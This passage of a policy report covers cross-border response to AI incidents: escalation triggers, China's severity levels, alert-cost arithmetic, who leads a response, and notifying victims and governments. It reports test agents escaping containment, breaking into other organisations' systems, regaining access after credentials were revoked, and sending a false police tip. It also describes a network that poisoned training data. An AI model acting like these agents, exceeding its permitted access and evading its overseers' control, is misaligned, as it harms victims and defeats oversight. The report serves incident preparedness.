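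Gomez and colleagues argue that a severe incident is a domestic matter if one country can handle it, but the fifth criterion escalates every severe incident. The same team wrote the criteria and judged the cases, with no outside standard for the right answers, so the tests cannot show how often the criteria would miss a serious incident or raise a false alarm.

### China's four levels

In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted an emergency guide for generative AI services. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. The committee's 2024 draft called the levels particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence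 service security emergency*. Under that draft, providers were to grade an incident by its effect on operations and data, the business losses and the harm to society. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that under the final guide, the grade also depends on how important the affected service and data are.

An incident's severity level determines how providers report it. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* describes immediate reporting for "Level 3 and above" and routine reporting for the rest. Chinese emergency plans usually count level 1 as the worst. If the guide does the same, only the mildest incidents would be reported routinely.

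Officials will find this scale familiar because the industry ministry (MIIT) has a trial plan for data-security emergencies, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, with four equivalent levels. An official who has dealt with a serious data leak will have some idea of what a "severe" AI incident calls for. Zhang and colleagues note that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

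The weakness is that business losses and social harm mostly become visible after an incident. The theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone would score low on both, although the importance of the stolen data might raise its grade. Zhang and colleagues also observe that China's current AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and security, and less with catastrophic risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate principles for grading AI risks, but these grade the risk of a system rather than an incident already under way.

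### When a false alarm is worth it

Suppose a joint alert costs *C*, whether or not the event turns out to be serious, and an early alert avoids a loss of *B* if it is. If *p* is the chance that the event is serious, alerting saves *p* × *B* on average. It is worth the cost when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. With invented figures of $2 million for *C* and $50 million for *B*, the threshold is 4%.

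Suppose that monitoring tools flag 1,000 events, 10 of which are serious. A trigger catches 90% of the serious events, which is 9, and sends a false alarm for 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. Only 9 of roughly 59 alerts are real, or about 15%. That is well above the 4% needed to break even, although most people receiving the alerts would call this a bad alarm. The alerts cost about $117 million in total and avoid losses of $450 million.

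That calculation counts only the time people spend on each alert. False alarms also make people slower to respond to later alerts, an effect known as alert fatigue. If this effect does another $6 million of damage per alert, *C* rises to 8 and the threshold to 16%, which makes the same trigger slightly worse than sending no alerts.

| Situation | Threshold (*C*/*B*) | Share of alerts that are real | Worth alerting? |
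|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4% | 15% | Yes |
| Alert fatigue raises *C* to 8 | 16% | 15% | No |
| Alert fatigue, but false alarms fall from 5% to 2% | 16% | 31% | Yes |
| Original costs, but only 1 event in 1,000 is serious | 4% | 2% | No |

The last row is the most troubling for AI, because nobody knows how many flagged events are serious. Gomez and colleagues point out that too few AI incidents have been recorded to provide reliable baselines. Organisations that set a threshold today are guessing at one of its main inputs, so they should record how each alert turned out and adjust the threshold accordingly.

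The formula also helps explain why a developer may stay silent when an alert would be worthwhile for the group as a whole. Suppose the developer bears the full cost of 2, in embarrassment and staff time, but only 5 of the 50 in avoided losses would have been its own. Its private threshold is 40%, so it doesn't send an alert about an event with a 15% chance of being serious. This is a good reason to agree on thresholds before an incident, when no company knows whether it will send the alert or need it.

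A cheaper first step is to ask a few security teams whether they recognise a server name. This might cost $200,000 and save $20 million in a serious case, so it would be worth doing if the chance of a serious case is above 1%. Evidence that is far too weak to justify a joint response across six countries can therefore be enough to justify asking.

### Three kinds of incident

**A control incident.** When OpenAI opened its incident on 5 July, the known harm was not severe enough to escalate the incident under the 2026 proposal. Escalation would then have depended on whether OpenAI could confirm that it was able to shut the agents down. Its responders had just revoked the agents' credentials and would probably have said yes, although the agents soon got out again. The incident would then have been judged by the near-miss criterion, which depends on how much damage the staff could imagine.

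The health regulations' questions, adapted to AI, work better here. It was unusual for agents to use a package service as a message board, and agents looking for a way into the network might well reach other organisations. That gives two "yes" answers. The evidence for both was available on 27 June, although this result partly depends on hindsight.

By 13 July, Hugging Face had been attacked by agents it could not identify. Read strictly, the proposal calls for immediate escalation in this case, because an unknown developer cannot confirm that it has control. But Gomez and colleagues applied it less strictly in their own tests. In one, they chose only an alert after an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, even though nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model.

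**A stolen model.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. If the model is dangerous and nobody has confirmed that it is contained, the 2026 proposal requires immediate escalation. The arithmetic supports this because an early alert might help responders find the copy while there is only one, and *B* shrinks each time someone copies it again.

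An intruder who only uses a model on its developer's machines is easier to deal with than one who steals the weights, because the developer can cut off access. The group that got into Claude Mythos Preview in April appears to have been this kind of intruder. Its intrusion would not have met the trigger for stolen weights, but it might still have justified alerting other companies that relied on the same contractor.

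**Many small harms from one model.** Suppose a coding model deletes a few files at each of 40 companies in three weeks. Each company records a minor fault, which might rank as "general" on China's scale. Gomez and colleagues would have assessors add the harms together because the events share a technical cause and fall within about 30 days of each other. They allow about 60 days when the common factor is the setting or the people affected, and 90 when different models independently show the same behaviour.

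These windows look too short. Anthropic's model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in two groups, one in May and one in August, more than 30 days apart. Assessors who followed the rule would have treated the groups as separate events, even though the same model made the same mistake both times. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms use a six-month window for related computer failures, which would have counted both groups as one event.

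It is even harder to decide when an ongoing harm needs a joint response. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this alone triggers escalation, the escalation will never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise, as financial regulators do with fraud losses. Companies would need to count cases in the same way, but OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things.

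### Who has the evidence

A trigger for a joint response works only if the person responsible for it can tell whether an event has met it. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" to describe how developers see the dangerous behaviour while everyone else sees the harm. They argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers have the least incentive to report. They also recommend basing triggers on things developers can observe, such as a model's behaviour, until someone can connect that behaviour with harm elsewhere.

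One company can notice that its own model keeps causing the same problem, but only a central body with records from several developers can notice that different models are failing in the same way. Even those records would not have revealed the Pravda network, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered. The network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, planted propaganda for AI models to absorb in training. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time.

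The health regulations let the WHO act even when a government has reported nothing. The WHO can use unofficial reports, including news stories, and ask the government to verify them. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours. An AI body with a similar power could take a victim's evidence to every large developer and ask whether the agent was theirs. This would still depend on developers answering honestly and keeping logs good enough to identify the agent.

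### Events that no list foresaw

Any fixed set of triggers is based on past incidents and ones its writers could imagine. This is why the old health rules did not cover SARS. Gomez and colleagues want regular reviews of their immediate triggers, but a review helps only with incidents similar to earlier ones.

They also considered novelty as a criterion but dropped it, arguing that their pattern and near-miss criteria already cover the parts of it that matter. This is unconvincing because, in their own procedure, an event with no precedent just goes on to an individual assessment, and its novelty carries no weight.

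The usual answer is a discretionary route, which lets a responder escalate on judgement alone when no trigger applies. Under the health regulations, for example, a government can consult the WHO confidentially about an event it does not have to report. Discretion has its own risks, because the people who use it may be tired, loyal to their employer or worried about looking foolish. It is safer if anyone may use it to escalate an event that meets no trigger, but nobody may use it to hold back one that does.

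On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff used their judgement and let the test continue. A written prompt might have helped them more than a general permission to raise concerns. If the person on duty answers yes to "Is this unusual or unexpected?", they make one call to a named contact outside the team. If they also answer yes to any of the other questions, the call becomes a joint alert.

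## Deciding who leads

A joint alert puts several organisations on the same call, and they may want incompatible things. For example, the victim and the investigator may disagree about whether to wipe a server. If nobody has settled beforehand who decides, the organisations will argue about that too while the agent keeps running. Some arrangements for who decides also need contracts or laws, which nobody can write during an emergency.

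Participants in simulated AI crises at the research organisation RAND came to a similar view. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detailed response plan, written before the crisis, was one of the three capabilities they most wanted.

A lead organisation sets priorities and settles conflicts among responders. It doesn't have to be the most senior or most expert body, and it doesn't take over the others' legal powers.

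### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | How it works | Conditions that favour it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commander | One person sets objectives and gives orders | One site, one main task, responders who accept the commander's authority | Responders act alone; orders arrive after events have overtaken them |
| Unified command | Organisations with separate legal powers agree on one set of objectives and keep their own authority | A few organisations hold powers that none of them can give up | Members follow rival plans or refer every disagreement to their superiors |
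| A lead for each function | One body leads on repair, another on investigation, and so on | The tasks need different skills and powers | Work falls between functions; a victim gets opposite advice from two leads |
| A convenor without authority | One body calls meetings and keeps a shared record | Rivals or governments that will not take each other's orders | Meetings end without decisions; members send people who cannot commit them |
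| No lead | Each organisation adjusts to what the others do | Few organisations, and harm that is slow or easy to undo | Duplicated work; nobody knows which tasks are unclaimed |

An incident can involve several of these arrangements at once. For example, a company might put one commander in charge of its own staff while working with other companies as an equal.

A single commander for an entire cross-border AI incident is unrealistic because no one has legal authority over all the responders. A fire chief can give orders to fire crews, but a company cannot order a competitor to suspend a model, and a government cannot order foreign police to seize a server.

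The Hugging Face incident had no overall lead. This mattered little once the two companies made the link, because neither needed the other's permission to act. If agents had still been active at ten companies, the lack of a lead would have mattered much more.

### The Incident Command System

The best-known method for putting one person in charge of many organisations came out of a bad fire season. In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed 885 homes. According to Moynihan (2007), in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, the fires crossed jurisdictions, and responders who had no common language or communication systems often worked at cross-purposes. California's fire agencies responded by designing the Incident Command System (ICS), which works as follows:

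1. The first qualified responder on the scene takes command and keeps it until someone formally takes over.
2. Everyone uses the same terms for roles and equipment.
3. As the incident grows, the commander delegates four functions and keeps the fifth, which is command itself. Operations does the work on the ground, planning gathers information and drafts the next plan, logistics finds people and supplies, and finance and administration handles costs and contracts.
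4. Each supervisor manages three to seven people, ideally five. This limit is called the span of control. If a supervisor has too many people, the commander adds another layer.
5. The command team writes an action plan for each working period, often the next 24 hours.
6. To transfer command, the outgoing commander briefs the successor on the situation, the plan and the resources, and they tell everyone when the change takes effect.
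7. If several organisations have legal responsibility, their representatives form a unified command and agree on one plan.

The attack on the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 shows the last two steps in practice. James Schwartz, an assistant fire chief from Arlington County, set up command within minutes. His superior arrived and left him in charge because Schwartz had more recent experience of running incidents. Schwartz knew the situation called for a unified command, but at first he thought events were moving too fast for one. At 6 p.m., more than eight hours after the plane hit, he called the main organisations together and explained how they would switch to unified command.

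### How well incident command works

Moynihan used official reviews, interviews and testimony to compare the responses to the attack on the Pentagon, two California wildfires, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and Hurricane Katrina. He describes the Incident Command System as a hierarchy laid over a network. The commander has formal authority, but the responders come from separate organisations and also need to trust one another.

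The Oklahoma City case is the most useful for the dispute over the server. The bomb killed 168 people in a federal building, which became both a rescue site and a crime scene. The fire chief, the police chief, the mayor and the senior FBI agent met there and agreed that the fire chief would be in command, with the FBI in charge of the crime scene. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, initially wanted control, but the attorney general told it to assist. The FBI accepted that rescue came before investigation, and the fire chief promised that his crews would keep in mind the need to preserve evidence. There were in effect two commands, and the arrangement worked because everyone knew which had priority.

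The wildfires were harder to manage, even though firefighters had invented the Incident Command System (ICS). In 2003, the Cedar Fire spread overnight from a national forest into the city of San Diego. Plans went out of date before commanders had set up a command structure, and San Diego's fire department lacked officers with ICS training. Some crews acted on their own. A review of that season's fires distinguished independent action, which follows the leader's known intent when central command isn't working, from "freelancing", which means acting without any guidance.

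AI agents can also act faster than a committee. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took control of an underlying machine about four hours after the first alert. A unified command that took eight hours to form would have been too late, so each company's duty staff need standing permission to cut off access before a command forms.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre drew on nine disasters in which federal search and rescue teams took part. NIMS is the national standard that spread the Incident Command System (ICS) from firefighting to all US emergencies. They found that ICS works best when its users belong to a community, when the demands are routine for them, and when few new groups or improvised ways of working emerge. They expected that the attempt to apply it to every disaster would fall short.

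An AI incident that involves several companies is likely to meet none of the three conditions. Security staff at the developer, the victim and a foreign cybersecurity agency may never have spoken to one another, and few of them will have handled an escaped agent before.

Time can partly make up for this. Moynihan also studied ICS in California's 2002–2003 outbreak of Exotic Newcastle Disease, a poultry disease that had last struck 30 years earlier. Federal, state and private responders had to work with people they didn't know. They recovered from a disorganised start, but had more than a year to do it.

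The evidence is fairly weak. Moynihan's cases differ in size and speed as well as in who was in charge, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the command structure. The case studies also rely heavily on official reviews, some written by the organisations involved.

Still, the findings favour incident command within a single company, where staff already work together and regularly deal with outages. Google, for example, bases its outage procedure on ICS. The common terms, formal handover and shared action plan are worth borrowing between companies, because none of these requires anyone to obey a rival. Copying only the chain of command would also depart from the original design. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015) notes that ICS began as one element of a wider scheme for coordinating agencies during severe wildfires.

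### Hurricane Katrina

Katrina struck the US Gulf coast on 29 August 2005 and flooded New Orleans. More than 1,500 people died. It was the first major disaster since the Department of Homeland Security had introduced new national rules, which required ICS but left many officials unsure who was in charge. At least three commands operated in the field:

- FEMA's federal coordinating officer was the commander of the federal response under the rules and was supposed to work in a unified command with a state counterpart.
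- The principal federal official was supposed to be the department's eyes and ears, without making operational decisions. The first person in the post, FEMA's director Michael Brown, tried to bypass his superior and deal directly with the White House. His successor, Admiral Thad Allen, set up a separate command and made operational decisions anyway.
- A military task force took requests from local governments and acted on them without coordinating with the federal field office. The Defense Department's position was that only the president and the defense secretary could command its forces.

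The conflict between the two civilian posts ended only when Allen also replaced the coordinating officers in all three affected states. It was foreseeable, because a large exercise in April 2005 had already revealed confusion about the two roles. After the hurricane arrived, Louisiana brought in consultants to teach its officials ICS.

Better leadership could not have prevented the Hurricane Katrina disaster. The storm affected 92,000 square miles, cut more than 3 million telephone lines and put emergency centres out of action. Moynihan attributes the storm's impact mainly to this scale. But *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* describes officials there using unified command, so the new rules did not make it impossible. The comparison with Louisiana is imperfect because Mississippi had no flooded city the size of New Orleans to evacuate.

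ICS won't help officials if they can't put it into practice under pressure. Its defenders argue, with some justification, that Katrina exposed a failure to use the system rather than a flaw in it. *Lessons We Don’t Learn* found fractured command among the failures that recur in reports on major incidents.

The two civilian posts are the clearest warning for AI. A government that appoints an AI coordinator, or sets up a body such as the White House's AI task force, needs to specify whether the coordinator or body can overrule the agencies that already have a role.

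### The UN's cluster approach

International relief agencies divide leadership by sector. After weak responses in Darfur and elsewhere, they adopted the cluster approach in 2005 and first used it after an earthquake in Pakistan that October. Each cluster has a lead agency, such as the WHO for health and the World Food Programme for logistics.

The lead agency brings together the organisations in its sector, tracks who is doing what and looks for gaps. It can't give orders to the charities in its cluster, but as the "provider of last resort" it must try to fill a gap itself if nobody else will, as far as access and funding allow.

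Two research organisations, the Global Public Policy Institute and Groupe URD, evaluated the approach in six countries in 2010. They found that it had made leadership more predictable, exposed gaps and reduced duplication. But clusters often left out national and local organisations, many coordinators managed meetings poorly, and coordination between clusters was mostly ineffective. In Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, many clusters met in English inside a UN base that local organisations struggled to enter.

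A response to an AI incident with a lead for each function would probably have the same trouble where functions meet. If the developer leads on stopping an agent and a cybersecurity agency leads on helping victims, someone has to pass the list of stolen passwords from one to the other. The duty of last resort is worth copying because a task with a named lead can still go undone if the lead only has to coordinate it.

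### The US model for cyber incidents

The United States also divides leadership by function when it responds to cyberattacks. The arrangement comes from Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), in which the White House (2016) set principles for the federal response to incidents affecting either government or private organisations. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, also from 2016, builds on the directive. A draft revision, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), describes four lines of effort:

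| Line of effort | Lead | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Asset response | CISA | Help victims protect their systems |
| Threat response | Justice Department and FBI | Investigate and pursue the attacker |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its cyber threat centre | Gather and share intelligence on the threat |
| Affected entity response | The victim | Manage its own response |

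In a significant incident, the federal leads can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to agree on objectives and resources, but none of them commands the others. If they can't settle an issue, it goes to the White House-run Cyber Response Group, which can refer it to more senior officials. This escalation route is the part most worth borrowing, because it gives responders a way to settle disputes without choosing a commander.

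Companies can join the coordination group only in limited circumstances. The government first invited some in March 2021, after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers.

The model would cover some control incidents. PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident doesn't require a human attacker, so an agent's break-in would qualify. But an incident is "significant" only if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public confidence. The Hugging Face break-in may well not have met that standard, and a coordination group may not be formed for an incident that falls short of it.

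Threat response is also a poor fit for a control incident, because the FBI's job is to find and pursue the attacker and there isn't one. If agents investigate the developer instead, its lawyers may limit what it tells CISA, which needs the same information to help victims.

### What is in force in late 2026

PPD-41 appears to remain in force, and no replacement has become public, but it may change. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* describes plans to re-examine the directive and update who leads and coordinates incident response. The White House published its new cyber strategy on 6 March 2026 (Archie, Boynton and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Combating Cybercrime*).

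The response plan is in a similar position. Bracken (2024) reported in *CISA pitches updated cyber incident response plan as an ‘agile, actionable’ framework* that CISA asked for comments on a draft update in December 2024. There is no sign of a final version, so the 2016 plan seems to be the latest one the government has adopted.

The agencies named in these documents have also changed. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described CISA in October as still recovering from major workforce cuts. In August 2025, the national intelligence director announced plans to merge the cyber threat centre into other parts of the office. Organisers who rely on the chart should check that each lead still has the staff to do the job.

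### The arithmetic of a central hub

If ten organisations all keep in direct contact with one another, they need 45 lines of communication (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If they all report to a central hub, they need only ten. Twenty organisations would need 190 direct lines or 20 lines to a hub. More than 500 organisations took part in the response to Hurricane Katrina, enough to form about 125,000 pairs.

But if the hub fails, all ten organisations are cut off unless they have another way to reach each other. If one of the 45 direct lines fails, the two organisations it connects can still pass messages through the others.

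A hub can also cause delays. If its staff take ten minutes to read and forward each message, and all ten organisations send one at the same time, the last message goes out after 100 minutes, whereas a direct message would have arrived immediately.

FEMA was a weak hub before Katrina. It had left 15 to 20% of its posts vacant to save money. Its national response teams had shrunk from at least 125 members after September 2001 to about 25, and one official described their capacity as "theoretical". The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) identifies the same problem in preparations for AI incidents, where response capacity exists only in plans.

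Responders can combine the two designs. The hub handles decisions that affect everyone, while direct lines connect the pairs for whom a delay would do the most harm. These might link the developer with the victim, the developer with the cloud provider, and the victim with its national cybersecurity agency. With the ten lines to the hub, that makes 13. Connecting everyone to a backup hub adds ten more, for a total of 23, about half the 45 needed to connect every pair directly.

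### A lead chart for a control incident abroad

Suppose an agent escapes from a test at a US developer, rents machines from a cloud provider and breaks into a freight company in Australia, all without anyone telling it to.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend dividing responsibility according to what each party controls, what it knows and how well it can respond. The chart below applies that principle.

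| Task | Suitable lead | Who holds the post today |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Developer | Developer |
| Isolate the rented machines | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Lock the agent out and repair the damage | Freight company | Freight company |
| Give the freight company technical help | Australia's cybersecurity agency | The same agency |
| Coordinate the Australian government | Department of Home Affairs | The same department, if officials treat the event as a cyber incident |
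| Coordinate the US government | A group of federal agencies | Uncertain unless the incident is "significant" under PPD-41 |
| Look for other victims | A body that can question several developers and cloud providers | **Nobody** |
| Examine the developer's evidence independently | An investigator whom the developer did not choose | **Nobody** |
| Settle conflicts between responders in the two countries | A convenor that both sides accepted in advance | **Nobody** |
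| Approve a restart of the tests | Developer, with an outside reviewer | Developer; **nobody** has the reviewer's post |

The roles that are already filled mostly go to whoever owns the systems involved, since each company controls its own. No one holds the remaining roles, which require a body to act across several organisations. Outsiders sometimes do part of this work by invitation, as METR did for OpenAI.

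US officials know that responsibilities are unclear. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, which led to a report called IR 8621. NIST's summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026), says that coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users still need clarifying. The freight company may be none of these, so guidance written only for those three groups could leave out the victim.

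NIST's plans could also produce conflicting charts. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed one set of guidance for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction. The developer would probably treat its escaped agent as a malfunction, while the freight company would follow ordinary cybersecurity guidance. If the documents name different leads, the two companies will join their first call expecting different people to run it. In their voluntary practices, NIST, NSA and CISA only ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and notify the government.

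Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 places AI incidents within the government's existing crisis framework. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the policy charity Good Ancestors argue that this could leave the wrong people in charge. The framework's closest category is a cyber incident, which affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these.

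The freight company's case does fit the category, so the cybersecurity minister would lead and Home Affairs would coordinate. But Grundy and Sadler point out that AI developers, data-centre operators and safety experts are mostly unfamiliar with Australia's emergency system. They want a plan that introduces these people to officials before an incident and specifies who can authorise steps such as restricting a model or pausing a service.

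The main risk of a new plan is that officials may first encounter it during a crisis, as many did during Katrina. Grundy and Sadler's proposal would reduce this risk by working through the body that already brings responders together in Australian emergencies. It may be enough to add AI companies to that system and name a lead for incidents that don't involve a computer breach.

Many victims will be in countries with fewer existing institutions for handling AI incidents. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near-misses.

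Responders could fill some of the vacant posts without new laws. They could choose the convenor by the ICS rule that the first on the scene takes charge until someone formally takes over. Whoever sends the joint alert would then run the first call and keep the shared record. If the freight company sends it, the company will be busy, so it could hand over to Australia's cybersecurity agency within the hour. The agency could not give orders to the US developer, but it could make sure that someone was responsible for every task.

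The parties could also agree in advance on the same priorities as in Oklahoma City. Stopping the harm would come first, and whoever did so would protect the evidence as far as possible. In the dispute over the server, the victim would disconnect it at once to stop the agent from using it, then wait a fixed time before wiping it so that an investigator could copy it.

The investigator's post is harder to fill voluntarily. A developer that can choose its investigator after an incident can also limit what the investigator sees, so the appointment has to come from a law or a contract signed beforehand.

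Every row of the chart also needs a named person, a deputy and a phone number that someone answers even at weekends, when OpenAI's agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face.

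## Notifying affected parties and governments

In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the break-in, then emailed a general public inbox.

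Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. It could have avoided both the delay and the wrong address by deciding in advance whom to notify and how much evidence it needed before notifying them.

### Whom to tell first

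The first calls should go to the people who can do most with the news:

1. Affected parties who can still limit the harm. Only they can cancel their own passwords and disconnect their own servers.
2. Suppliers whose products the agent used. A software maker can fix a flaw for all its customers, and a cloud provider can isolate a rented machine.
3. Authorities. A cybersecurity agency can look for other victims and get through to those that ignore a stranger's email.
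4. Other developers exposed to the same failure. They can check whether their own agents have found the same way out.
5. The public. Most people can do nothing with the news, but a victim that nobody has identified may recognise its own case.

This list is in order of priority, but a developer with enough staff can make the first three calls within the same hour. If someone's life is in danger, emergency services come first. Other developers move up the list if they are running tests in the same faulty environment at the time, as Irregular's clients may have been. If the developer can't tell whom its agent has harmed, a public statement may be the only way to reach those affected.

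Some recipients of a notification are both authorities and affected parties. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The police were the affected party, and they needed to know the tip was false before they spent time on it.

### What a first notice should contain

The sender of a first notice usually knows only part of what happened. The notice should separate what the sender has confirmed from what it suspects, and tell the recipient what to do in either case. For the Australian freight company in the earlier example, it might read:

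A first notice to an affected company could read: "Notice 1, 3 March, 14:20 UTC. An AI agent from our test has used a password belonging to your booking system. We have confirmed that it logged in at 11:05 UTC from the server named below. We suspect it copied other passwords, and we do not know whether it changed any data. We have stopped the test but cannot rule out that a copy is running elsewhere. Please immediately cancel the account named below, disconnect the booking server, and search your logs for our server's name. Please do not wipe the booking server. You can reach our duty officer at the number on our public security page. We will send the next update by 16:20 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new."

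The notice leaves out the cause because the company can lock the agent out without knowing it. It also directs the reader to a published phone number, since an unexpected message about stolen passwords looks a lot like phishing. It should never include the passwords themselves.

At this stage, warning affected parties immediately is usually better than waiting for certainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stolen password costs its owner $200,000 for each day it keeps working, and that replacing a password needlessly costs $10,000. The developer is 50% sure that the password is stolen and could find out for certain in a day. On average, waiting would cost the owner $100,000, while an immediate warning would cost $5,000 in needless replacement. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of theft is below about 5%.

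Early notice helps a regulator less than a victim, who can cancel a stolen password. Reporting to the regulator a day later may do little harm, while a wrong first report could send its investigators after the wrong company. This is a reason to set different deadlines for notifying victims and regulators.

Early notices will contain mistakes. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face guessed wrong about what kind of model had attacked it, but the disclosure was still worth publishing. A correction should be numbered, identify the statement it replaces and go to everyone who received the original. If it reverses an instruction, such as which server to disconnect, the sender should also phone the recipients.

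The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on best practices for service providers when communicating under pressure* (2026) links good communication during an outage to both the response and the provider's credibility. A company that misses a promised update loses some credibility and makes the response less effective.

### The ten US key practices

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices run through five stages, from preparation to reporting. In outline, they ask a developer to:

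1. Design technical controls. Give agents only the access they need, limit communication between them, and build a way to cut them off quickly. Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup.
2. Get staff ready. Set criteria for severity, run drills, work with outside auditors, and open a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident.
3. Monitor for unexpected activity.
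4. Test and secure the monitors.
5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence, including logs that an agent can't alter.
6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity.
7. Verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
8. Coordinate with affected parties.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information publicly.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the agencies' guidance as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments where AI systems are tested. The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that month that frontier developers did almost exactly this, because their tests produce too much data for people to read. The agencies also want senior executives to be briefed on the risks and then take part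 in decisions to pause or restart a project.

**Affected parties.** Under the eighth practice, developers should "coordinate" with affected parties, while under the ninth they should "notify" government. "Coordinate" is the better verb for victims because they have evidence that the developer lacks. Hugging Face's reply to OpenAI on 20 July, which included the server name, solved the case. The inbound channel in the second practice matters for the same reason. A victim that suspects a developer's agent needs somewhere to write, and whoever reads the message needs the power to check the developer's test logs.

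**Government.** Hoefer explains that the guidance opens channels for reporting both incidents and near-misses to the three agencies. Over time, the agencies could use these reports to learn which controls keep failing and whether an unfamiliar event belongs to a known type, but only if companies describe events in comparable terms. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA's general form for cyber incidents now asks for details in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The same terms would suit much of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, but they would be of little use for describing an unrequested visa application.

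CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours. The rule that would put the law into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. The law places the duty to report on the victim, so if an AI agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report the incident. CIRCIA would not require the agent's developer to report it solely because it developed the agent.

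**The public.** Publishing early can alert victims who haven't been identified, but it can also reveal a flaw to attackers before the supplier has fixed it. One solution is to publish twice, as OpenAI did with a short statement on 21 July and a technical report on 26 August. By contrast, when Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

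### Do the practices serve victims?

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies' guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. There is a good case for this view, since reporting is the last of the five stages, after recovery, and the NSA (2026) describes the aim as helping organisations to contain incidents "and then report". A developer that followed the stages in order would warn the victim only after securing its own systems and preparing to restart its tests.

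The agencies say that organisations should apply the practices continuously throughout an incident, so a careful reader would not wait to apply them. Addressing developers also makes sense, since they run the agents and have the logs. But the practices are voluntary, and they give victims no right to be told anything or to see the developer's evidence. Victims usually have to pay for their own repairs too. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to apply to an agent that acted by itself.

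A smaller problem is that the NSA's announcement describes control incidents as having "real-world impacts", but the guidance also counts events that affect nobody outside the developer. A company that read only the announcement might fail to report an agent that escaped control inside the company's own network.

The agencies could fix much of this without a new law. They could say that victims should be notified first, suggest a deadline measured in hours, and publish a page of advice for companies that have just learned an AI agent was in their systems. NIST already plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, which would be a natural place for that page.

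### What the law requires

The table sets out the main legal duties and the EU's voluntary code. New York's law takes effect only at the start of 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
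| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same |
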